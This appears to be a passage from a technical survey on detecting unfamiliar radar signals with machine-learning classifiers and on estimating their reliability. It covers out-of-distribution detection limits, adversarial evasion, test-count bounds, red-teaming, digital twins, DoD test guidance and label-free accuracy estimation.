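In *Out-of-Distribution Radar Detection with Complex VAEs*, Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues (2026) used reconstruction error to find weak targets at sea. They trained a variational autoencoder on noise and sea clutter, the unwanted echoes from waves. A variational autoencoder encodes each input as a probability distribution instead of a single point. Theirs handled I and Q as one complex number throughout so that it could use the echo's phase. The researchers set the threshold on separate clutter data, allowing 1 per cent false alarms.

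In simulated clutter with occasional strong spikes and added noise, the autoencoder needed an SNR 2 to 3 decibels lower than a standard adaptive detector at most target speeds. On two real recordings from the South African coast, it did worse than the standard detector on targets barely moving towards or away from the radar, but better at most other speeds. Echoes from these slow targets resemble those from waves. After the researchers evened out the clutter, combining the two detectors lowered the required SNR for slow targets by 1 to 2 decibels on one recording and 0.5 to 1 decibel on the other.

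Rouzoumka and colleagues used autoencoders to detect echoes in clutter. An echo differs from the training data more obviously than one radar differs from another, so their result supports using autoencoders to detect that something is present. The base-station test gives reason to doubt that they can also detect that a transmitter is new.

Tests with unknown radar transmitters rely heavily on simulation. According to *Physics-guided deep metric learning with continuous time embeddings* (2026), secrecy and export rules prevent researchers from publishing intercepted military signals, so the paper uses the Turing Synthetic Radar Dataset to test a method for sorting pulses by transmitter. Each training file contains up to 90 transmitters and each test file up to 110, with fixed, alternating or jittered pulse repetition intervals. The unfamiliar transmitters in such a test come from the same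 simulator as the familiar ones, so they probably differ from them less than a deliberately hidden mode would.

### Can a detector learn without examples?

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when a learner that sees only known signals can succeed at all. They call the task learnable if, as the training data grow, the learner's loss approaches the lowest loss that any classifier available to it could achieve. This must hold for every unknown distribution in a permitted set. The loss is

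R_α = (1 − α) R_in + α R_out,

where R_in is the loss on known signals, R_out is the loss on unknown ones and α is the share of unknown signals. The training data reveal neither α nor what the unknown signals look like. Roughly speaking, learning can succeed only if a single classifier can be the best on known signals and the best on unknown signals at the same time.

Overlap generally makes this impossible. If the same received signal could come from either a known radar or a new one, accepting it causes errors on the new radar and rejecting it causes errors on the known one. The better choice depends on α. The total variation distance V, which earlier limited classification accuracy, also limits detection here:

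detection rate ≤ false alarm rate + V.

If V is 0.1 and the false alarm rate is 5 per cent, no detector can catch more than 15 per cent of the unknown signals, however many known signals it has learned from.

Fang and colleagues prove that detecting unknown signals can be unlearnable even when known and unknown signals don't overlap, if the unknown signals may lie anywhere else. Finite recordings don't show exactly where the known signals end, and an unknown class could begin just past that boundary. They also prove that learning can succeed under certain restrictions on the possible distributions, given a suitable choice of classifiers.

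For a radar, some of these restrictions come from the limits of the reachable signal set. Developers can simulate signals from that set and use them to tune the detector, although the base-station experiment suggests they should tune it on many different kinds of unknown signal.

### When rejection is the wrong answer

An open-set classifier should reject a signal from a new class because none of the known labels is correct. But if the classifier's job is to name the radar type, a new mode of a known radar still has a correct label, and rejecting the signal would withhold an identification the crew needs.

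Researchers disagree about what to do with such covariate shift. Tamang and colleagues argue that a model should keep giving the right label under covariate shift and reject only new classes. Mondal and Sundaramoorthi would flag a known transmitter's new frequency mode as well, because the network's answer may be unreliable. The right choice depends on the probability q that the label is correct and on the costs. If a wrong label costs C_w and a rejection costs C_r, the system should accept the label when

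q > 1 − C_r / C_w.

With C_w at 10 and C_r at 3, it should accept labels that are more than 70 per cent likely to be right.

An OOD score measures how unusual a signal is, which is different from q. Latshaw's I/Q network usually misclassified signals with unfamiliar carrier offsets, so rejecting them would have been sensible. Rejecting the same signals would have discarded mostly correct answers from Snoap's cumulant network. In the two-radar example, if B rather than A moves to 9.4 GHz, the pulses are just as far from the training frequencies, but the label B is correct.

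A detector that uses the classifier's features partly avoids this problem, because those features may already exclude changes that don't matter. But the features can also exclude what makes a new class different, and then the detector can't detect that class.

The pulse-sorting network built by Wu and colleagues switches to its single-pulse path instead of rejecting unfamiliar input. A classifier could also give a less specific label, such as "a radar, type unknown". *Conditional-Hierarchical Open-Set Deep Learning for Robust Radio Signals Intelligence* (Al-Jarrah and Alsusa, 2026) describes a classifier that could do this. It first separates drones from ground transmitters. For drones, it then identifies the model and finally the flight state. For ground transmitters, it separates radars from communications and then identifies the waveform.

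Making each step depend on the previous one raised accuracy for one drone in flight from 41.5 to 86.2 per cent. That figure is for known classes, so it doesn't measure how well the system rejects new ones. For rejection, Al-Jarrah and Alsusa combine two Gaussian-mixture detectors, one using the network's features and the other its class outputs. These detectors act before the three steps, so a rejected signal gets no label at all. If each step had its own detector, an unfamiliar radar could still get the label "radar".

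A suitable test of a hierarchical detector would be to leave one radar waveform out of training and check whether the detector still classifies it as radar. Leaving out all the drone signals would make the test too easy, because they are real recordings, while the ground signals used for training are simulated and have different sampling rates. A detector could separate the two groups by these differences without learning anything about drones.

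### Adversaries who know about the detector

In the tests with unknown base stations, drones and modulations, the researchers held out classes that were already in their data sets. They didn't look for signals that would pass the detector. An adversary with a copy of it would look for the reachable signal with the lowest score:

min_{x∈S} s(x).

An opponent may not need a clever search to find a new mode that passes the detector. If 5 per cent of its possible new modes usually pass, and it tries 20 of them at random against its copy of the detector, it has a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one that passes. A detection rate of 95 per cent on randomly chosen unknown modes is therefore weak protection against an opponent that can choose which mode to use.

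The rejection defence for radio classifiers by Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues made attacks harder even for an adversary with full knowledge of it, but those attacks were small changes to familiar signals rather than entirely new waveforms. *An Uncertainty Quantification Framework for Deep Learning-Based Automatic Modulation Classification* (2025) also uses adversarial perturbations as its out-of-distribution test. An adversary who also wanted a low uncertainty score would design those perturbations differently.

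In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) defeated all ten of the published methods they examined for detecting perturbed images, using attacks designed with each detector in mind. A radio adversary has less freedom than someone who can edit every pixel. But the image detectors had also looked effective until someone attacked them directly, and radio detectors tested only on held-out classes have not yet faced such an attack.

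Using several detectors makes evasion harder if they measure different properties, such as waveform, pulse timing and direction, but it also produces more false alarms. If two detectors each reject 5 per cent of known signals and make independent errors, a system that rejects a signal when either detector does will reject almost 10 per cent of known signals.

An adversary can also trigger the detector on purpose. Cheap decoys could send hundreds of unfamiliar but harmless signals. A detector that flagged them all as unfamiliar would score perfectly on AUROC and FPR95, but the crew would still have to work out which alarms came from a missile radar.

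## How can reliability be estimated before deployment?

Adversarial training and rejection both leave some signals that defeat a classifier, so a force planning to use one has to estimate how often it will be right. The standard method is to test the classifier on signals drawn at random from the operational profile. This method fails when an adversary controls part of the profile. Testers then need to know how well the classifier does on the signals it handles worst, and how fully their tests cover the signals the adversary can produce.

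### Counting error-free tests

Suppose a classifier makes no errors in n independent tests drawn from the operational profile. If its true error rate were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5 per cent:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

It takes 299 error-free tests to show that the error rate is below 1 per cent, and 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1 per cent.

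A good classifier can easily fail such a test. One with a true error rate of 0.5 per cent, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 per cent chance of classifying 299 signals without an error. Testers can allow one error if they plan to use about 470 signals, or two if they plan to use about 630. They have to choose the number of signals beforehand, because extending the test whenever an error occurs lets too many bad classifiers pass.

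The tests must also be independent. The earlier formula for clustered data suits this problem well because an error rate is an average. If all 299 pulses come from one recording and their errors have a correlation of 0.1, they are worth about 10 independent tests, and the bound rises from 1 per cent to about 26 per cent. The result also applies only to the network tested, so the count of tests restarts from zero after retraining. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI-enabled systems, warns that repeated training on the same data can produce different models.

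For most signal classifiers, unrepresentative test signals are a bigger problem than too few tests. If a classifier makes 150 errors in 1,000 independent tests, its estimated error rate is 15 per cent, with an upper bound of about 17. It is much less certain that those 1,000 signals resemble the ones the classifier will receive in use. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2021) advises military evaluators that a larger test set reduces random scatter in the result, while a more varied one reduces bias. Testing ten times as many signals from the same test range would narrow the interval, but the estimate could still be wrong.

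### Weighting the cells

Testers who know the error rate for each kind of signal can recalculate reliability when the mixture changes. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, divide the possible inputs into small cells. For each cell i they estimate the error rate λ_i and the probability P_i that an input in use falls there. The probability of error on a random input is then

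E = Σ_i P_i λ_i.

Each cell is small enough that all inputs in it should have the same label. Testers can therefore generate new inputs close to a labelled example and count the errors without labelling each new input. The table applies the formula to three invented cells, which are far larger than those the method uses.

| Cell | Share of signals in use | Error rate | Contribution to total error |
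|---|---|---|---|
| Common mode, strong signal | 70% | 2% | 1.4 points |
| Common mode, weak signal | 25% | 20% | 5.0 points |
| Rare mode | 5% | 60% | 3.0 points |

The total error rate is 9.4 per cent. The shares and error rates are estimates, and the method combines their uncertainties into a confidence bound on the total. If testers try 100 signals in the rare mode, the standard error of its error rate is about 5 points, which adds only 0.25 points of uncertainty to the total. If the rare mode's share could be 3 points too low, the total could be 1.6 points too low. Better intelligence about how often the radar uses the rare mode would therefore reduce the uncertainty much more than further tests of that mode. If the share later rises to half of all signals, testers can use the same table to calculate the new total error rate, 33 per cent, without new tests.

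Dong and colleagues tried the method on underwater and ground vehicles, in settings where no adversary chooses inputs to cause errors. They estimate the proportion of a cell's inputs that the network gets wrong, because they consider requiring zero errors unnecessary and unrealistic. Using a proportion makes sense for random noise, but an adversary that can place its signal precisely could produce one of those inputs every time.

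Radio signals also have too many dimensions to divide into small cells. A recording of 1,024 I/Q samples contains 2,048 numbers, and dividing the range of each number in two would produce 2²⁰⁴⁸ cells. Testers would have to define cells by a few settings, such as pulse repetition interval and signal-to-noise ratio, and signals within one cell would still differ in many other ways.

### Bounding the worst cell

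If the adversary sets the profile, the shares P_i are unknown. But a weighted average can never exceed its largest term:

Σ_i P_i λ_i ≤ max_i λ_i.

A bound on the worst cell's error rate therefore holds for every mixture of the cells that the adversary might send.

This guarantee requires many more tests. With 1,000 cells and a 5 per cent chance of a misleading bound in each, up to 50 bounds could be wrong on average. For 95 per cent confidence in all of them together, each cell can have only a 0.005 per cent chance of misleading the testers. The number of error-free tests per cell is then

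n ≥ ln(0.05 / 1,000) / ln(0.99) ≈ 985.4,

or 986, which makes nearly a million in all. At the rate that Clark and Michaels assumed for their recordings, one example every 0.2 seconds, a laboratory could transmit a million signals in about 55 hours. But 1,000 cells allow only about four levels for each of five settings. Ten settings with four levels each would make more than a million cells, and testing them at the same rate would take 11 years.

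Hardly any classifier could pass 986,000 tests without an error. Even one with a true error rate of one in a million would have only a 37 per cent chance of doing so. A more realistic target would be an error rate below 10 per cent in every cell. Demonstrating this takes 94 error-free tests per cell, or more if the testers allow some errors.

Testers who look for the cell with the most errors can be misled by chance. Suppose that all 1,000 cells have a true error rate of 10 per cent and each gets 100 tests. The worst cell will typically show about 20 errors, twice the expected number. Retesting the worst few cells with fresh signals would separate real weaknesses from bad luck.

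Even a million error-free tests would miss some weaknesses, because each bound applies to the average error rate over a cell. Suppose one cell covers PRIs from 0.8 to 1.0 milliseconds and the classifier always fails between 0.9000 and 0.9002. This range is a thousandth of the cell, so 986 random tests have a 37 per cent chance of missing it. The cell's average error rate is below 1 per cent, but an adversary that found this range and stayed in it would defeat the classifier every time.

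Testers can rule out such slivers if they can prove that the network's outputs change slowly. If no output changes by more than K per unit of distance, and the top output leads the next by m at a tested signal, the label cannot change within a distance of m/(2K). With a lead of 2 and a K of 10 per megahertz, the label cannot change within 0.1 MHz on either side. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends proofs of this kind as a complement to physical tests. But Dong and colleagues point out that the classic methods do not scale well to large networks and inputs.

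Signals outside every cell are a bigger gap. If they make up a share q of the total, the testers can guarantee only that

E ≤ (1 − q) λ_max + q.

If λ_max is 1 per cent and q is 10 per cent, the bound is 10.9 per cent. An adversary that always uses a modulation missing from the test plan raises q to 100 per cent, which makes the bound useless.

### Covering pairs of settings

When testers cannot test every combination of settings, they can choose signals so that every pair of levels from two different settings occurs in at least one signal. This method, combinatorial testing, comes from software engineering and assumes that most failures depend on only a few settings at once. A radar with five settings, each divided into ten levels, has 10⁵ = 100,000 combinations. There are ten ways to choose two settings and 100 pairs of levels for each choice, or 1,000 pairs in total. Each test signal contains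 ten of these pairs, so covering them all takes at least 100 signals, and usually somewhat more. Covering all 10,000 triples takes at least 1,000 signals.

Pairwise coverage is the share of possible pairs of levels from different settings that a data set contains, and it can reveal poorly planned recordings. For example, five settings with ten levels each give 1,000 pairs. Varying one setting at a time around a standard configuration takes 46 signals and includes every level of every setting, but covers only 190 pairs, or 19 per cent. Drawing 46 signals at random would cover about 37 per cent.

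The same count can compare two data sets. If T is the set of pairs in the test signals and L the set in the training signals, the share of test pairs missing from training is

|T \ L| / |T|,

where T \ L means the pairs that are in T but not in L. The Department of Defense manual suggests a similar check, comparing the feature interactions in a data set with those in the operational environment. The calculation needs no access to the network. This makes it useful when testers know little about the algorithm, a situation that Freeman, Kerr and colleagues (2023), in *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation*, studied for the Pentagon's test office.

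Testers should treat the class as one of the settings. In the earlier two-radar example, this would have shown that the training data included both radars and both frequencies but lacked the pairs "A at 9.3 GHz" and "B at 9.1 GHz".

A pair missing from the training data shows where an error might occur, but not how likely it is. Testers can estimate that likelihood by comparing accuracy on signals whose pairs all appeared in training with accuracy on signals that have a missing pair. Signals in the second group may also be weaker or harder to classify for other reasons, so a fairer experiment would add the missing pairs to the training data and test the new network on the same signals. Latshaw and colleagues did something close to this for a single setting when they trained on two ranges of carrier offset together.

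Their results also show that the levels must be narrow enough. If testers divided offsets from zero to half the sampling rate into ten equal levels, offsets of 0.001 and 0.01 would both fall into the lowest level. The coverage measure would then not distinguish them, although the I/Q network trained on one could not handle the other.

### Plotting accuracy against distance

Coverage does not distinguish a signal just outside the training range from one far outside it. MIT Lincoln Laboratory recommends a robustness curve, which plots a model's performance on a series of increasingly different test sets against their distance from the training data. Evaluators should prefer a model that stays above the required accuracy over a greater distance, even if it does slightly worse on data similar to its training data. By this standard, Snoap's cumulant network would rank above Latshaw's I/Q network.

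The laboratory recommends drawing one curve for random changes and another for the worst change of each size. It also recommends changing the real phenomenon where possible, not only the recorded measurements. For a radio signal, shifting the frequency in software is easy, but retuning the transmitter is a better test because it also changes how the amplifier and antenna behave.

A more useful measure of distance here than the Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average amount by which the test values would have to move to match the training values. For a network trained on offsets below 0.001, a test set at 0.03 is about ten times as far away on this measure as one at 0.003. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, one of the measures MIT Lincoln Laboratory suggests for comparing distributions, would be infinite for both sets, because the divergence of the test distribution from the training distribution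 is infinite if the test set contains values that cannot occur in training.

The curve may fall because distant signals are harder to classify, as weak signals were for Krzyston's networks, rather than because the network generalises badly. Evaluators can correct for this by training a second network on the distant signals and plotting the difference between the two networks' accuracies.

The curve can show, for instance, that accuracy stays above 90 per cent for offsets up to a certain size. It does not give the accuracy for a reserve mode, because that mode's distance from the training data is unknown.

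### Withholding whole emitters

Evaluators design the shifts in a robustness curve, so they may leave out changes that real equipment would bring. MIT Lincoln Laboratory therefore also recommends holding out whole categories of data and testing on threats and sensors that were absent from training. For a classifier of radar types, evaluators could train on data from all but one individual radar, test on that radar, and repeat for each of the others.

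The sample size in such a test is the number of radars. Suppose that the classifier reaches the required accuracy on all 12 radars when each is withheld in turn. Twelve successes in 12 trials give an upper bound of

1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 22%

on the share of similar radars on which it would fall short. Recording a million pulses from each radar would not lower this bound. If the team withholds six modes instead, the bound is 39 per cent. Both figures assume that the withheld items are a random sample of those the classifier will meet, and an opponent does not choose its reserve modes at random. The team should therefore report the worst result as well as the average.

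Each of these tests uses a network trained without one radar, whereas developers will want to train the final network on all of them. The final network will probably do at least as well, but no withheld radar will be left to test it on. Testing it requires someone outside the development team to hold back a few radars until development is finished.

The Department of Defense manual similarly requires an independent test set, in addition to the test data that developers and testers share. This set must have no examples in common with the other data, and the developers must never receive it. It must contain both new and familiar kinds of examples, allow for spurious inputs, and grow over time. Some or all of it may be synthetic.

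Keeping the test set secret matters even if the developers are honest. Suppose they submit 20 versions of a network, each 90 per cent accurate, to the same test of 1,000 signals and keep the one with the highest score. If chance affects each score independently, the chosen version will seem about 1.8 percentage points better than it is. MIT Lincoln Laboratory recommends using a fresh test set at each milestone, or having the evaluators run the model themselves so that the signals stay secret. It also suggests asking the developers to predict their score, because a result far below the prediction is a sign of overfitting.

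### Searching for failures

A random test seldom finds the signal that an adversary would look for, so some testers act as the adversary. *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Martinez and colleagues, 2023) describes how a red team at an organisation such as Sandia National Laboratories, where they work, could assess a system. The team should be independent of the developers, so that its members can report bad news without fearing for their careers. It first agrees what the imagined adversary knows and can do. It then compares the training data with samples from the place of use, retrains the model independently if it can, and tries to make the system fail. An intruder who can change a threshold in a configuration file or replace the stored model can cause a failure without crafting a signal.

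Software can make testing more efficient by choosing which conditions to test. *T&E of Cognitive EW* (Tate, 2020) cites the Range Adversarial Planning Tool, which the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory developed for autonomous systems. The tool learns from simulations how a system's performance varies with the conditions, then concentrates further tests where performance changes most steeply. For a signal classifier, this might include conditions at the edges of the range covered by its training data.

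The failure rate in such a search is not an estimate of reliability. Dong and colleagues draw the same line between testing to find faults and testing to assess how often they occur. Suppose that a red team sends 100 signals from a suspicious region and 100 from everywhere else, and the classifier gets 30 and 1 of them wrong. The raw error rate is 15.5 per cent. If the suspicious region makes up only 2 per cent of the operational profile, the error rate in use is

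0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 1% ≈ 1.6%.

The error rate is 30 per cent against an adversary that always transmits from the suspicious region, or higher if the classifier does worse on some signals there than on others. All three numbers are correct, so a test report should state which one it gives.

A red team's worst finding is a lower limit on the maximum error, while the worst-cell bound is an upper limit under its own assumptions. If the team finds nothing, that is weak evidence of reliability until someone has measured how well the team searches. One way to measure this is to give the team several classifiers, each trained without a different radar mode, and count how many of these planted weaknesses it finds. A team that misses half of them has probably missed some real weaknesses too, and the real ones may be harder to find. The team also has to search again after every repair, since the new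 network may fail on different signals.

### Simulated receivers and real ones

Testing at this scale requires a controlled source of signals. *Using Digital Twins to Tame the Testing of AI/ML Systems* (Zurn and Arndt, 2023) proposes combining a digital twin with a hardware-in-the-loop rig to test a warning receiver that has learned components. The digital twin is a software copy of the receiver that could run faster than real time. The rig sends radio signals into the real receiver in a laboratory, so it includes the real filters and amplifiers but can't run faster than real time.

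A scenario generator simulates a flight past threat radars and other transmitters. Software converts this scenario into pulse descriptor words and then into I/Q samples, adding the effects of motion, delay and reflections. A separate learned model creates waveforms outside the parameter ranges of known radars. Zurn and Arndt want a tool to measure how much of the signal space the scenarios cover, because many parts of the simulation affect the final data and testers can't judge coverage by eye.

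They expect the receiver's analogue front end to be the hardest part to copy. Their simplified twin bypasses it, so the samples lack its noise and distortion unless testers add them artificially. They therefore insist on checking the twin against data from open-air ranges. They have proposed the design but not measured its accuracy, and they acknowledge that some electronic-warfare testers would rather spend the money on live tests. They also cite a 2022 Pentagon review, which found that about 7 per cent of the programmes under the test office's oversight had built or planned a digital twin, and that none had used one for operational testing.

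Testers can measure how far to trust a twin by playing the same recorded signals through it and through the real receiver. Whenever the real receiver is wrong, either the twin is wrong too or the two disagree, so

P(receiver wrong) ≤ P(twin wrong) + P(the two disagree).

If the twin makes no errors on 299 signals from the profile, and the twin and the receiver agree on another 299, the receiver's error rate is below 2 per cent with at least 90 per cent confidence. Testers can then use the twin for most of the testing on signals of that kind. The comparison should use the version of the network that will fly, since compressing a network to fit an aircraft's processor can change its outputs. Testers can also send the novel waveforms to the hardware rig, but tests on the rig or the twin cannot show whether an opponent's reserve mode resembles any of them.

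### Building an assurance case

Each kind of test leaves gaps, so testers often combine results from different tests in an assurance case. Tate, at the Institute for Defense Analyses, defines an assurance case as a structured argument that a system is dependable enough to field in a defined context. He applies the idea to cognitive electronic warfare, which uses artificial intelligence to recognise and counter signals.

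Tate argues that the usual evidence is too weak for such systems. They have too many possible states for exhaustive testing. Design of experiments, which varies known factors systematically, falls short when testers don't know all the factors and can't assume that performance changes smoothly. A monitor that watches the system and intervenes creates interactions that also need testing. He also wants the case to cover every way an adversary, the environment or a teammate could cause a failure through the system's inputs, including its sensors, stored data and training data.

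His method works backwards. The planners write the claim, decide what evidence would convince a sceptic, and only then choose the measurements, instruments and test sites. Suppose the claim is that a classifier identifies 20 radar types at least 90 per cent of the time when the SNR is above 5 decibels. It might rest on these premises:

| Premise | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| The test plan includes every kind of signal these radars can send | Physical limits, intelligence, pairwise coverage |
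| Accuracy is at least 90% in every cell of the plan | Independent tests in each cell, followed by a red-team search |
| The developers have not seen the test signals | Records kept by the independent testers |
| The fielded receiver behaves like the one on test | Paired tests of twin and hardware |

If the doubt about each premise is at most 5 per cent, the doubt about the claim is at most 20 per cent. Testing can reduce the doubt about the second and fourth premises to a known level. The first premise depends on judgement, and an adversary with a reserve mode would make it false. No number of tests within the plan can rule this out, so the case should either state the premise as an assumption or limit the claim to the signals in the plan.

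The claim also has to be about something the crew needs. CNAS (2025), a US defence think tank, cautions that technical measures may not correlate directly with performance in operations. For example, a classifier that labels 95 per cent of pulses correctly is of little use if the correct label appears too late for the crew to respond to a missile.

### Official test guidance

DoD Manual 5000.101 took effect on 9 December 2024 and still appears to be in force. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* kept by DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, has entries up to April 2026 and lists no change to the manual's parent instruction since the manual took effect, though it records only major updates. The manual may be replaced soon, because as of March 2026 the Pentagon planned to revise its weapon-testing policies by the end of the year, according to GAO, Congress's auditor.

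According to CSIAC (2025), a defence information centre, Pentagon manuals set out what testers must do and guidebooks explain how to do it. The manual on testing AI concentrates on supervised learning, which it treats as the most mature area for its procedures. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, but ordinary signal classifiers fall within its scope. Test plans must describe how the test data relate to the training data and identify conditions that could push the system outside its expected limits. The survivability tests that the manual groups under live-fire testing must include attempts to evade the model, poison its data and extract information from it.

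Test organisations have to set their own criteria for how much testing is enough. The manual suggests the dissimilarity between test and training data as one possible measure. Two programmes could therefore follow the manual and produce very different evidence. The result also depends on the share of new signals in the independent test set. If a classifier is right on 95 per cent of familiar signals and 40 per cent of new ones, it scores 89.5 per cent when a tenth of the test signals are new and 67.5 per cent when half are. Testers can avoid this ambiguity by reporting the two accuracies separately.

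The guidebook for developmental testing, which takes place while a system is still being built, acknowledges that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because they have many parameters and are sensitive to small input changes. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, likewise considers dedicated operational tests insufficient by themselves and wants to use data from a system's whole life. Freeman and colleagues have developed Bayesian methods for combining results from contractor tests, simulations and operational tests.

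One common Bayesian approach counts each earlier test as a fraction of a new one. Suppose a classifier made 100 errors in 10,000 laboratory tests and 5 errors in 100 tests on a range. If each laboratory test counts as a twentieth of a range test, the laboratory contributes the equivalent of 500 tests with 5 errors, and the combined error rate is about 1.7 per cent. The error rate in the range tests alone is 5 per cent. The laboratory data still carry most of the weight in the combined estimate, so when the two sources disagree, testers should find out why before combining them.

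All of these rules need independent testers to carry them out. The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026) cites GAO figures that the Pentagon's test office shrank from 126 staff to 30 and that 90 programmes left its oversight. On 30 July 2026, the office withdrew 25 years of unclassified annual reports from public access because it feared that adversaries could use AI to combine them into detailed profiles of weaknesses. An opponent could use such a profile to plan its next waveform. But the reports were also one of the public's two main sources on how major weapons perform in tests, and without them outside researchers will find it harder to check whether estimates made before deployment are accurate.

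## How can reliability be tracked in use without labels?

An accuracy estimate made before deployment goes out of date when an opponent changes its signals. Comparing the classifier's answers with the true classes would require labels, which a receiver does not record. Analysts may not identify a radar until weeks later, if ever. Several methods instead estimate accuracy from the many unlabelled signals the receiver collects and the classifier's scores for them. Each method assumes that something has stayed the same since the team made its labelled recordings.

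### When a score can serve as a probability

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match its success rate, so that it is right on 80 per cent of the signals to which it gives a top score of 0.8. Cohen, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating AI Models for Wireless Communications via Conformal Prediction*, write this condition as

P(y = ŷ | p(ŷ) = π) = π for every π from 0 to 1,

where y is the true class, ŷ is the classifier's answer and p(ŷ) is its score. A calibrated classifier can still be useless. One that gives each of 24 equally common modulations a score of 1/24 is perfectly calibrated and right about 4 per cent of the time.

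To measure calibration, testers sort n labelled signals into bins by top score and compare the average score in each bin, conf(B_m), with the share of correct answers, acc(B_m). The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of signals in each bin:

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|.

Suppose the classifier gives 600 signals an average score of 0.95 and gets 92 per cent of them right, and gives another 400 an average score of 0.85 and gets 65 per cent right. The ECE is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 20, or 9.8 percentage points.

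Radio classifiers tend to be overconfident even on familiar signals. *Efficient Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration via Variance-Based Smoothing* (2025) tested a conventional network on a data set it calls Radio. Answers with confidence scores between 0.8 and 0.9 were right only about 65 per cent of the time. *An Uncertainty Quantification Framework for Deep Learning-Based Automatic Modulation Classification* compared a single network, an ensemble of 15 networks and a Bayesian network, which averages its predictions over many plausible sets of weights. The single network gave scores above 0.8 more often than the other two. The Bayesian network's predictions hardly varied from one set of weights to another even when its answer was wrong, both in heavy noise and at an SNR of 8 decibels. The ensemble's members disagreed more when they were wrong, which is more useful to an operator.

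Temperature scaling is a remedy that takes little computation. Developers divide the network's outputs by a constant T before the softmax and choose T on labelled signals. With outputs of 4, 2 and 1, a T of 2 lowers the top score from 0.84 to 0.63. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does not change. In *MUSE* (2026), which covers millimetre-wave sensing, this step reduced the ECE by 45 to 70 per cent on four data sets.

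These improvements apply to signals like those used to choose T. Measuring ECE requires labels, so a team can measure calibration on its labeled recordings but has to assume that it holds in use. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) warns that radar detectors tend to become overconfident when echoes differ from the training data. The modulation study with 15 networks tested altered signals but reported accuracy on them rather than calibration. *ELC* (2026) evaluates a radar pulse classifier that withholds doubtful answers. Its tests use synthetic data at different noise levels, so they provide evidence mainly about noise and little about new modes.

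### Reading accuracy off unlabelled signals

If a classifier stays calibrated in use, its average top score equals its accuracy. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) introduced average thresholded confidence (ATC), which needs a weaker assumption. ATC uses labelled signals to set a threshold t so that the share of scores below t equals the known error rate. It then estimates the error rate in use as the share of unlabelled signals with scores below t.

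Suppose the top scores on ten labelled signals are 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.55, and the classifier gets two of the ten wrong. ATC can set its threshold at 0.75, because two scores fall below it, which matches the number of errors. The two wrong answers need not be the two with the lowest scores, because ATC matches only the totals. Ten new signals without labels score 0.98, 0.96, 0.91, 0.88, 0.82, 0.74, 0.72, 0.66, 0.60 and 0.51. Five are below 0.75, so ATC predicts an accuracy of 50 per cent. Using the average of the new scores as the estimate would give 78 per cent, but this classifier was already overconfident on the labelled signals, where its average score was 0.86 and its accuracy 80 per cent.

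For a second estimator, the team trains two networks on the same data from different random starting weights and takes the share of signals on which they disagree as the error rate. Suppose that for some group of signals, 80 per cent of such networks would answer A and 20 per cent B. Two networks picked at random disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32 per cent. If the true class is A for 80 per cent of the group and B for the rest, a random network is wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, which is also 32 per cent. The two rates match here because the networks' answers split in the same proportions as the true classes, so this method also relies on a form of calibration.

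Garg and colleagues compared the estimators on images and text, using temperature scaling in every case. The table shows the average error of each estimate in percentage points. The version of ATC shown uses the entropy of all the class scores instead of the top score.

| Test data | Average confidence | Two-network agreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural changes | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
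| CIFAR-10, artificial distortions | 11.9 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| Digits from other collections | 14.8 | 24.4 | 3.5 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| New subgroups, Entity-13 | 21.6 | 20.6 | 6.6 |
| New subgroups, Living-17 | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| New subgroups, Nonliving-26 | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

ATC is the most accurate in every row. The last three rows matter most here, because their test images show known classes through subgroups that were missing from training, much as a known radar might appear in an unrecorded mode. In those rows, ATC's estimates are off by 7 to 18 points on average, so a classifier with an estimated accuracy of 85 per cent could easily have a true accuracy of 70. The same rows also give a lower bound on calibration error outside the training data, because the ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. It must have averaged at least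 22 to 30 points on these images, even after temperature scaling.

Garg and colleagues prove that ATC works in a simple model of shift. In that model, the classifier relies partly on an accidental feature, like the carrier frequency in the earlier two-radar example, and that feature's link with the class weakens in use. But if the range of the genuine feature also shrinks, ATC overestimates accuracy. *Label-Free Performance Estimation* makes the corresponding objection for radar, that the relation between confidence and error that a team finds on its own echoes may not hold in the field.

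### One set of signals, two error rates

Garg and colleagues prove that unlabelled signals determine a classifier's accuracy only if the assumptions about the shift also determine P(y | x), the probability of each class given the signal. Even a better estimator would therefore need such assumptions.

In an invented example, radars A and B each send half of the recorded pulses. Of A's pulses, 90 per cent are short, compared with 30 per cent of B's, so 60 per cent of all pulses are short. A classifier that labels short pulses A and long pulses B has an error rate of 20 per cent. In use, 78 per cent of pulses are short. If each radar behaves as before but A has become more common, A now sends 80 per cent of the pulses and the error rate is 14 per cent. If instead 75 per cent of short pulses and 12.5 per cent of long ones still come from A, as in the recordings, the error rate is 22 per cent.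 Both explanations fit the unlabelled pulses perfectly, so no amount of further unlabelled data would show which is correct.

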